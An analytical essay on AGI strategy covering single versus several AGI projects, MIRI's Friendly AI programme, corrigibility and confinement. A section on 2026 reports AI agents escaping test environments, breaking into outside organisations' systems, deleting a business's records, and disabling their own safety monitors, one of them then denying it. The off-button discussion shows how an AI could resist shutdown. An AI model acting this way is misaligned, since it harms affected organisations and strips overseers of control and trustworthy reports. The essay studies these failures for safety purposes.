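A large lead in AI research does not by itself give a project power over others. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate only on tasks that computers can check automatically than on all tasks.

Some narrow AI skills are dangerous by themselves. thezvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* summarises a paper that lists advanced drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyber weapons as possible routes to military dominance. Other states can watch the factories that drones require, but cyber weapons are software, so a lead in AI research could turn into military dominance quickly and with little warning.

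Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead of others technologically and win a war, and that this could take less and less time as progress accelerates, but he did not expect a company to do the same. Kokotajlo answered that the company would not have to fight the government. He argued that once its own AI systems had taken over the company, it could take over the American state from within through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery". This route depends more on persuasion and access than on weapons, and it would fail if officials, judges or competitors noticed and resisted.

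The leader might also give up its lead voluntarily. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to reach fully automated self-improvement safely, and that it would slow or stop if the risk became unacceptable. A lab that is three months ahead loses most of its lead if it pauses for two months, unless its rivals pause too. Projects that stop least often to check what they have built are therefore the most likely to win decisively.

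### One Western project or several

Governments could also create a single project deliberately. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a merger of all Western AGI development with several separate projects. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but it might not reduce racing with China. Pooling the West's computing power could extend the American lead and leave more time for caution. China might respond by merging its own labs, stealing more Western technology or trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

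The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the best government protection, but it would be a more tempting target. Forethought thought merging would most clearly affect the concentration of power. When there are several labs, each has to sell good services to keep its customers, and experts at one can expose wrongdoing at another. A merged project would have no rival labs to compete with it or expose its wrongdoing, and it would be much closer to the government. This would make it easier for a small group to seize lasting control. The researchers' best guess, which they called very uncertain, was that merging would do more harm than good.

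That judgement depends on which danger is greater. More projects also mean more chances that one builds an AI it cannot control, so someone who considers this the main risk could reasonably prefer one careful project to five hurried ones. The Forethought researchers put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many people in the field do. They also thought that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers another version, in which several governments develop AGI together.

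Forethought disputed the claim that a single project is inevitable, which some people use to argue that governments should at least design it well. It expected rising training costs to reduce the number of labs, but argued that two could survive if the revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training it. It also argued that governments can work with private contractors without merging them. To keep the leading lab from gaining a decisive advantage, Forethought suggested outside oversight of how the lab trains and uses AI. It also suggested requiring the lab to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and to sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

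Under the estimate of 6.5, a tenfold difference in effective computing corresponds to roughly 15 index points, or a little over a year of progress at the recent pace. The last rule would therefore hardly affect labs three months apart, but it would stop one from getting thousands of times ahead. It would work only if the lab handed over the weights promptly, and sharing them would also create more places where they could be stolen.

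### A project that outsiders can see

Yudkowsky's early scenario could begin with a small team that no government could have regulated because nobody was watching it. The candidates in 2026 are publicly known companies with thousands of employees and enormous data centres, and a state programme of the same size would be hard to hide from other states. Outsiders can also obstruct such projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

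Governments therefore have choices that did not exist in the early scenario. If they act before a lab becomes too powerful, they can inspect it, tax it, require it to share its models or take it over. Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, later co-wrote a roadmap called "AI 2040", in which the United States and China are extremely open with each other about their AI research. He discussed the proposal on Lawfare's podcast.

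But outsiders can see a building much more easily than the speed of the research inside it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. Outsiders learn about automated research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Labs would have to publish these figures often, because if capability ever doubled every week, a lab that reported quarterly could go through 13 doublings between reports.

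## Friendly AI teams

If one project could still decide the outcome, someone has to make sure its AI has good goals. The earliest plan for this was a Friendly AI team, the local effort that Yudkowsky put ahead of broad reform. In 2011 the Singularity Institute told GiveWell that it was still laying the groundwork, and that the project itself could cost several million dollars a year once the institute had the right theory and people.

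Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, summarised the institute's case as he understood it. An AGI would probably act to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and humans would be unable to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible, so almost any function not designed with great care would lead to disaster. The institute therefore wanted a theory for making the first strong AGI Friendly.

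### What the team had to solve

The AI had to keep its goals through perhaps a million changes to its own code. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting them, the chance that they survive all of the changes is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 37 per cent.

For a 99 per cent chance, the error rate would have to be about one in a hundred million. A thousand successful tests support a claimed error rate no lower than about one in a thousand, and only if the AI later works in conditions like those of the tests. Yudkowsky expected much of the AI's reasoning to be probabilistic, but he wanted the core that approves changes to be as reliable as a mathematical proof.

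Requiring proof of safety creates a problem that MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. It arises when an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor will act on whatever it proves in some formal system *T*, so the first AI has to show that whatever *T* proves is true. If the first AI also reasons in *T*, Löb's theorem prevents this, because *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only when it can already prove *P*. The AI can therefore approve successors that use a weaker system than its own, but not, in general, successors that use an equally strong one.

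The programme also included decision theory, the study of which choices are rational. Standard theories give strange answers when others can predict or copy the agent, as they could with a computer program. In 2011 the institute's visiting fellows were working on updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the plan it would have picked before it learned anything about its situation.

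The team also needed to decide what goals to give the AI. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. By 2013 he had set it aside as too difficult for the time being. He guessed that specifying the AI's values would be 10 per cent of the work, and that the other 90 per cent would be building the rest of the AI carefully enough that those values kept working.

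He gave the example of an AI that makes people happy because its goal is to make them smile. It behaves well as long as making people happy is the only way it can produce smiles. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it covers the world with them. The AI always understood the difference between happiness and smiles, but its programmers misunderstood its goal. An AI can correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal. GiveWell had a similar impression in 2015, writing that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals.

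### Why MIRI chose this work

The best record of the reasoning behind the team is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, an edited transcript of a meeting on 27 October 2013. Karnofsky called the meeting because he and two friends kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what it was. The friends were Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there who now runs Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI.

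Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". MIRI would find people who could map the theoretical problems, and would raise enough money to pay them. He had never had much hope of handing a set of results to some careless AGI project 30 years later. In his view, the project that succeeded did not have to be MIRI's, but it had to care about safety from the beginning, far more than any AI project then did.

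His stated reason was therefore that the problem was neglected. He said that if the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, turned out to have a secret Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI's, he would conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on the problem. Neglect is a reason to work on a problem regardless of how many AGI projects there will be.

But his forecast that the neglect would last did depend on a sudden takeoff. He said he would be much more optimistic about civilisation if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat larger than the last, that people could plot on a chart. He did not expect such a series because he thought the worst problems would arise only after an AI had begun to improve itself explosively. He also said he would leave CEV to companies if he saw a gradual commercial path to it, and that they would probably work it out.

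Muehlhauser told the meeting that his expectations were more spread out than Yudkowsky's and that he had other reasons for moving MIRI from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013. He agreed that nobody else would do the technical research. He also thought that technical problems attracted more capable people, some of whom then became interested in strategy, and that academics responded to these problems better. Other groups had taken over much of MIRI's earlier work on strategy and community-building. He also expected people to discover some strategic facts only when they tried to build a Friendly AI, such as how many designs close to a good one would be worse than an indifferent AI.

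The table separates these reasons, and the two from Yudkowsky's earlier chapter, by whether they need a single decisive project.

| Reason to fund a team | Does it need one decisive project? |
|---|---|
| One safe AI is enough | Yes |
| Nobody gets a second try | Partly, since one of several AIs could also do irreversible harm |
| Nobody else is working on the problem | No, but the forecast that this would last relied on a sudden takeoff |
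| Technical problems attract able people and academic interest | No |
| Trying to build a safe AI teaches people about strategy | No |

Muehlhauser's reasons could justify a good research institute, but MIRI needed the claims in the first two rows of the table to justify a team that would build the first AGI itself or insist on a complete theory for whoever did.

### Whether safety has to come first

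Muehlhauser compared a Friendly AI to an autopilot. Engineers who need guarantees about an autopilot choose a different architecture from engineers who only want a program that works. He made a good prediction about the quickest route to AGI, which he thought was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but he considered this the wrong foundation for safety.

Steinhardt thought a project could add safety later if researchers had done more work on it. A project that builds safety in from the start needs the least technical research, but someone has to persuade it at the outset. Making a half-finished system safe takes more research but much less persuasion. His argument matters more when there are several projects, because a team that hopes to influence five companies has to work with the systems they already have.

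Amodei asked how much of a Friendly AI the requirement covered, and whether the AI could include a vision system that Google had built from neural networks. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that if the vision system only formed beliefs about what it saw and the learning method was well understood. He worried about the parts that choose actions, and most of all about those that change the AI itself. He argued that a designer who starts with a safe architecture can fit many ordinary components into it, but that probably nobody could add such an architecture to a large existing system.

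The participants also disagreed about which technology was winning. Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost, and Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the older networks, whose admirers had liked not understanding them, from newer ones with better theoretical support. He said more than once that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because people had found it easier to see what was happening inside an AI.

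According to MIRI's (2014) summary, Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. He was right about what would scale. That weakens the case for a programme that relied heavily on logic, but it does not show that statistical tests are enough. Yudkowsky objected that a test in one setting provides little evidence about a very different one, and his objection also applies to a larger neural network in a new environment.

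### One team or an academic field

Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI should build its own AI or instead produce public goods, meaning results anyone could use. He thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a group Yudkowsky had trained, and that it needed a large, varied community of excellent academics, like the one that works on string theory.

Yudkowsky said he would find this much more attractive if he could picture how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI when nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. If 90 per cent of the work is careful AI design, an open field would spread most of the knowledge a careless project needs. His answer relies on a strong form of the single-project assumption, in which a careless AGI appears soon after the knowledge does and decides the outcome.

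They also differed on how to recruit academics. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, because academics are trained to make problems precise. Yudkowsky believed MIRI had to solve 50 or 80 per cent of a problem before others could take it up. This explains why MIRI published so much on the Löbian obstacle. He told the meeting that it was not a big obstacle to AI and might never arise in practice. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he was puzzled that so many people thought he considered it crucial.

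A problem that the meeting discussed near the end has aged better. Yudkowsky asked for a design for an AI that pursues a goal but does not stop people from switching it off. Suppose the AI wants to stack blocks. It has stacked 20, will reach 100 if left alone, and expects a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the off button. If it does nothing, it expects

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 blocks.

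If the AI blocks the button, it expects 100. Its designers could give it points for being switched off, but with more than 80 it would rather press the button itself, and with fewer it would still resist. At exactly 80 it is indifferent, but only until its estimate of the final stack changes.

Steinhardt suggested an AI that stacks as many blocks as it can while always obeying an off signal. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would put its hand between the person and the off button, so the signal never came. Steinhardt agreed, but thought researchers had to solve other problems first, such as how an AI should represent itself as part of the world. Every company that builds autonomous AI needs a solution, no matter how many rivals it has.

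### Whether anyone could trust the result

Karnofsky's 2012 essay had raised a more basic doubt. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute's team switched on an AGI that it had formally argued was Friendly, even if 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the argument. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would be "the world's largest bet" on a theory nobody had tested.

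He quoted Wei Dai, the computer engineer who had proposed updateless decision theory, on cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove that a scheme is secure, only for someone to find later that the proof is wrong or that its definition of security left something out. Dai thought that proving an AGI Friendly would be much harder, and that researchers would not have decades to improve their methods.

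The objection is strongest in a first-mover world, where there might be no chance to correct a first error. This is the same scenario that made the team look valuable. Muehlhauser's worry that bad designs lie close to good ones strengthens the objection, because a careful team that narrowly misses its target might do more harm than a careless one that misses widely. Outsiders would also have to trust the team's motives. Under these assumptions, a group that built the first AGI would have power over everyone else, and a proof that its AI pursued the chosen goal would not show that the group had chosen well.

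Karnofsky's alternative was "tool" AI. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. He thought an AGI could similarly calculate which action scores best and explain the result without carrying out the action. People could then use it to study Friendliness, which might make all the earlier theory obsolete. He concluded that the institute was increasing the risk by encouraging people to build agents, meaning AIs that act by themselves.

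Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's essay and accepted that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* classed the proposal as a planning oracle that does not modify itself. In the comments under Karnofsky's essay, one commenter argued that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool than for an agent, even if a tool sounds safer when described in English. A systems administrator wrote that programs he uses at work go from answering questions to acting, because once a program's answers prove reliable, he lets it carry them out so that it stops interrupting him.

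At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky described a tool that designs a facility for making a malaria cure. To reach the goal efficiently, the plan includes a small AI labeled "malaria efficiency cure efficiency enhancer". The people who carry out the plan don't notice what they are building, even though nobody has tried to deceive anyone. Amodei objected that an AI forced to list the consequences of its plans would reveal the difference. Both agreed that much depended on how well people could inspect an AI's reasoning.

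Frontier labs now sell agents that write and run code for hours, which supports the administrator over Karnofsky on one point. Karnofsky was closer to right about feedback, since developers have had years to study weaker systems before building stronger ones, which a sudden jump from a secret project would not have allowed. He also expected better AI to help with the safety problem itself, and AI now does a good part of the research at frontier labs, though under human supervision. MIRI's summary records Yudkowsky's reply that by the time the tools were good enough, there might be too little time left to use them. Capability is doubling every few months, so that concern still applies.

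### Losing the race

Karnofsky also considered programmers who release an agent to gain power before their rivals do. They would already be ignoring ordinary caution, so he saw no reason to expect them to adopt a theory of Friendliness that slowed them down. He recommended security measures to stop them. One commenter replied that by 2080 any student might be able to afford enough computing power to build a dangerous agent, and that the world would then need a Friendly AI as a defence. This reply repeats the first-mover argument, but the threat comes from cheap computing rather than a sudden insight.

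A careful team also has to finish before careless ones do. Muehlhauser said it was "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a team at a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI. Yudkowsky said he did not think in those terms, but saw the problem and tried to direct resources to it. That attitude is admirable in a researcher, but it does not help a donor estimate the chance of success.

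The objection is much stronger now that AI is so expensive to build, because an independent team can affect the first AGI only through the companies or governments that build it. A team inside a leading lab is better placed, but it can't choose the system's foundations, and its employer faces pressure from customers and competitors.

### MIRI gives up on finishing in time

MIRI kept to technical research for several more years. In December 2020 it reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017 and said it was looking for more promising ones. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) said alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It also noted that ChatGPT had made many more people willing to discuss the danger.

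MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy had become its top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier development for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research internationally. Replying to a forum post by Roko (2024), a member of MIRI's communications staff said MIRI had set up a Technical Governance Team and still did some alignment research, though "much less than before".

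MIRI, which had argued for a local strategy, thus came to rely on one that needs most governments to cooperate. Yudkowsky had said at the 2013 meeting that politicians could understand asteroids and perhaps biotechnology, but not AI. Karnofsky and Amodei had thought it fairly easy to rally people behind safety. MIRI has since moved some way towards their view, if only because its other option looked worse.

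MIRI's stated reason for changing course was that the research would take too long, not that it had stopped believing in a decisive AI. In the earlier example, which used invented payoffs for a team and for broad coordination, slow research lowers the team's value in a first-mover world. If that value falls from 1.0 to 0.1, coordination is the better choice at every probability of a first mover below 100 per cent. A donor can therefore fully accept the single-project assumption and still decline to fund a Friendly AI team.

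MIRI had made slow progress over years of work on a demanding approach, which suited systems unlike the neural networks that the labs went on to build. Its pessimism is therefore weaker evidence about alignment research in general than about that approach. The pessimism still deserves some weight, because MIRI's staff had thought about the problem for longer than almost anyone.

### Safety methods that every lab can use

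Steinhardt told the 2013 meeting that he did not know of anybody working on how an AI should acquire its values, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. The field began to change by 2015, when GiveWell reported that Elon Musk had given $10 million for research on AI risks, about ten times MIRI's yearly budget, and that many prominent researchers had signed an open letter calling for such work. Amodei and Steinhardt, by then GiveWell's scientific advisers, listed algorithms that learn values as a promising topic.

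In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two competing labs, published a way to train an AI on human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Many other labs adopted the method, which they could do without starting over. It is closer to the public good Karnofsky had asked for than to the complete theory MIRI wanted.

Training an AI on human judgements does not answer an objection Yudkowsky raised in 2013. He pointed out that an AI that learns what people approve of also learns every way to fool them, because both lead to approval. This training makes an AI more useful and better behaved where people can judge its work, but it may learn to look good instead where they can't.

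An invented example shows when a modest method that everyone uses is worth more than an excellent one that a single team uses. Suppose that each project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it gets to AGI first. A careful team can cut its own risk to 1 per cent, but its method is so demanding that nobody else adopts it. A cheaper method would cut every project's risk to 5 per cent. If only the first AGI matters and the careful team has a chance *q* of building it, the chance of safety is

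0.99*q* + 0.90(1 − *q*) = 0.90 + 0.09*q*.

The cheaper method gives 0.95, so the careful team does better only if *q* is above 56 per cent. With five equally matched projects, *q* is 20 per cent.

The gap widens if any project's AI can cause a catastrophe, not only the first one built. With five projects and independent risks, the careful team's method gives a 65 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong, and the cheaper, shared method gives 77 per cent. But the shared method loses much of its value if the risks are not independent, because a hidden flaw would affect every lab at once. That is a reason to fund several approaches, including some that look impractical now.

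"Cheap" here mostly means quick. A lab with a three-month lead can accept a delay of two weeks, but not a year. Friendly AI as MIRI conceived it required new foundations for the whole system, so it suited a project with no close rival.

Some of the original programme has become more relevant as labs automate their research. When one generation of AI helps to train the next, a flaw in its goals could pass to its successors, which is the old problem of keeping goals stable. The standard need not be as strict as Yudkowsky's, as long as people test each generation before it builds another. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of preserving good goals, the chance of preserving them through ten steps is about 90 per cent. For a lab that ran one step a week, the chance would fall to about 59 per cent after a year, and the lab would have only days to find a mistake before the next generation inherited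 it.

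## Confining an AI

A team that cannot yet give an AI good goals can still confine it by limiting its contact with the outside world, which does not require the complete theory that MIRI wanted. The single-project assumption made confinement look more valuable because the AI would be in one place, but less valuable because it would advance quickly.

### One barrier, but not for long

If only one project matters, there is only one AI to confine. With no rivals to hurry them and no customers asking for access, a careful team could choose who talks to the AI and keep it confined for as long as necessary. The confinement would only have to last until the team had solved the harder problem of the AI's goals. The confined AI might even remove the need to confine others. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) attributes to Karnofsky the idea that the first team with an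 AI that only answers questions could use it to become powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI.

A hard takeoff would set the same barrier against a superintelligence almost at once. Suppose that a barrier holds until the AI is *M* times as capable as it was when the team built the barrier. If capability doubles every *D* months, the barrier lasts for

*D* × log₂ *M* months.

If *M* is 100, the barrier lasts about 27 months when capability doubles every four months, but less than seven weeks when it doubles every week. Making the barrier ten times stronger adds 13 months in the slow case and only 23 days in the fast one. Nobody can measure *M*, but whatever its value, the time the barrier lasts is proportional to the doubling time.

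| | One project | Many projects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff | One barrier, which holds for weeks | Many barriers, each of which holds for weeks |
| Gradual takeoff | One barrier, which holds for years | Many barriers, which hold for years if everyone maintains them |

Confinement is most valuable in the bottom left of the table, where a single project advances slowly. Few people in the early debate expected that combination. Yudkowsky expected a world near the top left, and the world of 2026 is at the bottom right.

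Confinement also helps less when a project has rivals. If a project keeps its AI confined for two years, but a competitor three months behind releases an equally dangerous one without safeguards, the first project has delayed the danger by only three months.

Even a lone project could not seal its AI off completely and still benefit from it. The philosopher David Chalmers considered keeping an AI in a virtual world, where people could watch it and decide whether to release it. But he pointed out that to be of any use or interest to people, an AI "must have some effects on us". Even observing it lets information out. A project therefore has to choose how much usefulness to give up for safety. A nonprofit with patient donors could give up a great deal, much more than a company that sells access to its AI.

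Muehlhauser asked whether people could safely confine a superhuman AI, and whether they could confine "all superhuman AIs that are created". The second question hardly matters to someone who believes that the first such AI will prevent or control all later ones. For anyone else, it may be the harder question, because even a perfect confinement design would not be enough if some developers chose not to use it.

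### What the early survey concluded

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey by Sotala of MIRI and Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, came out as a MIRI technical report in 2013, and a physics journal published a version in December 2014. On his website, Sotala called it the first comprehensive survey of what people had said about AGI risk. The technical report has more than 250 references, which makes it a good guide to opinion at the time.

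Sotala and Yampolskiy grouped confinement with other external constraints, which are restrictions that people impose on an AI from outside rather than build into its goals. They reported an apparent consensus that such constraints "might buy time when dealing with less advanced AGIs" but are "useless against truly superintelligent ones". The claim about superintelligent AIs rested entirely on argument, because there were none to test it on.

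They also wrote that many proposals depend on how hard the takeoff is, because an AGI is easier to control if people have more time to react and adapt. But they noted that after a soft takeoff, many AGIs might be spread throughout the economy by the time AI became far more capable than people, which would make a later, faster takeoff harder to contain.

Their survey allowed for a takeoff that starts gradually and then becomes sudden. They imagined ten years of soft takeoff creating a false sense of security before a hardware breakthrough. Automation could also make a gradual takeoff sudden. If people at first supply all the insight behind AI development, halving their share at most doubles the speed of development. Cutting their share from 50 per cent to 1 per cent could then speed up development by a factor of up to 50, by Amdahl's law, although the survey gives the figure as 99. A barrier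 that had held throughout the gradual phase might fail soon after the sudden phase began.

The survey gives several reasons why owners might loosen a barrier that works. Traders profit from acting faster than their competitors, and an army may not have time to ask a human to approve every decision. As rivals give their AI systems more control, others may feel they have to do the same. Someone who is dying, or on the losing side of a war, might release even a dangerous AI if it offered a small chance of survival. Most of these pressures come from competition, so a project without close rivals would face less of them.

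Sotala and Yampolskiy still considered confinement useful as a first line of defence. They suggested developing cheap, ready-made tools that even a team that had built an AGI unexpectedly, or that doubted the danger, might use. They recommended this cautiously, because a team that used a simple tool might think it had done enough. They also warned that adding confinement to a finished AI is much less reliable than designing the AI for it.

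The survey concludes that confinement could solve the general problem only if all successful AGI projects adopted it, at least until someone developed safe AGIs. This conclusion does not assume that a single project will decide the outcome, even though MIRI first published the survey. The survey states near the start that making only some AGIs safe is not enough unless something also prevents the others from doing considerable harm.

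### What changed with gradual progress and many labs

Gradual progress gives developers time to test a barrier against weak systems and repair it before they build stronger ones. It also lets them measure how often a barrier fails. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that, in one study by the UK's AISI, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent. But researchers can change the model or its surroundings and run the test again to see whether the rate falls. In a takeoff that lasted a week, they might not have time to repeat the test.

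Confinement is a bigger task when there are many AI developers and users. Every frontier lab has to confine its own models, including unreleased ones, and may depend on contractors to do it properly. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing partner, left a test environment connected to the internet.

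A lab can limit what its model does on the lab's own computers, but each customer decides what an AI agent can reach inside its business. Customers need their own barriers because they give agents access to email, files and payment systems. Several American banks are reportedly restricting what their agents can reach and reviewing how to stop them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

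A failure rate that looks excellent in a single laboratory may be too high for a whole industry, because so many people run AI agents. Anthropic found three breaches in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in every 47,000. At that rate, an organisation that ran a million such tests would have about 21 breaches. This estimate is rough, since the breaches came from particular mistakes rather than from chance.

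Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer confine the model, because it cannot switch off or monitor other people's copies, or restore limits that users have removed. This lack of control can help defenders. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a Chinese model on its own machines to counter an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face did not need the developer's permission to run the model, and an attacker would not have needed it either.

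Publishing a model's weights leaves each user to confine their own copy, and users may have neither the skill nor the wish to do so. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the best ones, labs that confine a dangerous capability can expect only about that long before someone publishes a model that has it.

### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026 several labs found that AI agents had acted outside the limits set for them. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced the protections that normally make them refuse such work (OpenAI, 2026). The agents, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, also gained access to four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI believed that they were looking for answers to the test rather than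 trying to cause damage.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its network on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, according to Hindustan Times. Computer scientist Stuart Russell said at the newspaper's summit in November that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype, tightened its controls even though this slowed research, and brought in outside experts to investigate.

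Anthropic then reviewed its own past tests and urged other labs to do the same. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In one of the four cases, a model downloaded a real business's user data and deleted some of its records. According to Cross, Meta also disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and reached an outside organisation's systems.

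OpenAI announced improvements to its test environments on 18 August, but they did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot during an information-search test. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such activity OpenAI had reported since its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In the meantime, Kahn adds, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents, some affecting American and Australian government websites. OpenAI said the September case had exposed a gap in its controls, and it paused training its most advanced models while it closed the gap.

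The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents doing internal coding jobs weakened their own monitoring in October. One switched off safety alerts on 3 October. Three days later the other removed its monitor and then denied it. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was still investigating whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

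### Confinement as one layer among several

Confinement is only one of the protections that can limit the harm an AI does. The model's training may make it refuse or stop, monitoring may alert its developer, and other organisations' defences may keep it out. In July, OpenAI had deliberately weakened the model's refusals, the barrier failed, and OpenAI was slow to detect the attack, but Hugging Face's own defences stopped it. Outside defences did worse in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, since two of the three organisations did not notice the breach. One of Anthropic's models stopped on its own, but only after it had compromised accounts unrelated to the test.

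Several layers are much safer than one if they fail independently. Suppose a barrier and a monitor each fail once in 100 attempts. Both will fail once in 10,000 attempts if the failures are independent, but about once in 200 if an agent that gets past the barrier can also disable the monitor half the time. The October cases suggest that this kind of dependence is a real problem. A lab gains little from adding monitors if its agents can alter them during ordinary work.

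One reply to these incidents is that most of them happened during testing, which is meant to find faults. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals in July to learn how dangerous they could be, so the attack was a poor guide to how its released products would behave. The labs also fixed the faults they found. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests, which it would probably have taken longer to do if each lab had kept its failures secret. In a statement that OpenAI published, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety. He has a commercial interest in openness, but Anthropic's review is a good example of his point.

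This reply is right that finding faults early is valuable, but it is less reassuring about the barriers, because the tests affected real organisations that had not agreed to take part. Labs also test their most capable models before releasing them, so a failure in testing may involve a more dangerous model than any the public can use. The September escape happened in a search test rather than a hacking test, and the October agents were not taking a safety test.

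Reports of trouble outside tests are also common. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. The count includes only reported incidents, so it may have risen partly because more people were using agents and looking for problems after the Hugging Face attack.

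Whether repairs can keep up depends on the speed of AI progress. The September escape came 33 days after OpenAI announced its improvements. If capability doubles every four months, an AI becomes about 20 per cent more capable in that time, so engineers repairing a barrier are still dealing with much the same kind of system. If capability doubled every week, the AI would become about 26 times as capable, and what the engineers had learned from the last failure might no longer apply. At that rate, capability would also have more than doubled in the eight days OpenAI took to notice the July attack.

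In Yudkowsky's classification of strategies, confinement was a local strategy when there was one decisive project, because one team could carry it out. With many projects, it becomes a unanimous strategy if a single escaped AI can cause a catastrophe, because every project must then confine its AI. Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable. If other people and their AI systems can stop an escaped AI, the world could survive occasional failures as long as most developers confined their models well.

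The incidents of 2026 are modest evidence that escapes are survivable at current capabilities, since none caused a catastrophe and Hugging Face defended itself with a model that anyone could run. They are also a reason to fund defences at organisations that might be attacked, as well as confinement at the labs. Sotala and Yampolskiy proposed cheap, ready-made tools for a team that built an AGI by accident, and such tools would now be useful to thousands of businesses that run agents.

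## Differential technological development, secrecy and open models

Differential technological development changes the order in which technologies arrive, so it acts before an AI is built, whereas confinement restrains an AI that already exists. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that one of the first attempts at it was Mohism, a school of thought in China's Warring States era. The Mohists tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states and taught defensive warfare to cities under threat. If sieges usually failed, rulers would have less reason to begin them.

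Bostrom named the principle of differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any technology that could make a lot of money, and governments can rarely stop everyone. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because small violations do little damage, but a single violation of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. He therefore proposed influencing the timing of new technologies, for example by developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear before biological weapons spread.

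He listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky (2008) also wanted Friendly AI before nanotechnology, but he counted faster computers as harmful because they make AI easier to build but not easier to give good goals. He doubted that defences would usually come first, since guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests and no shield can stop a nuclear explosion.

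### Speeding up safety or slowing down AI

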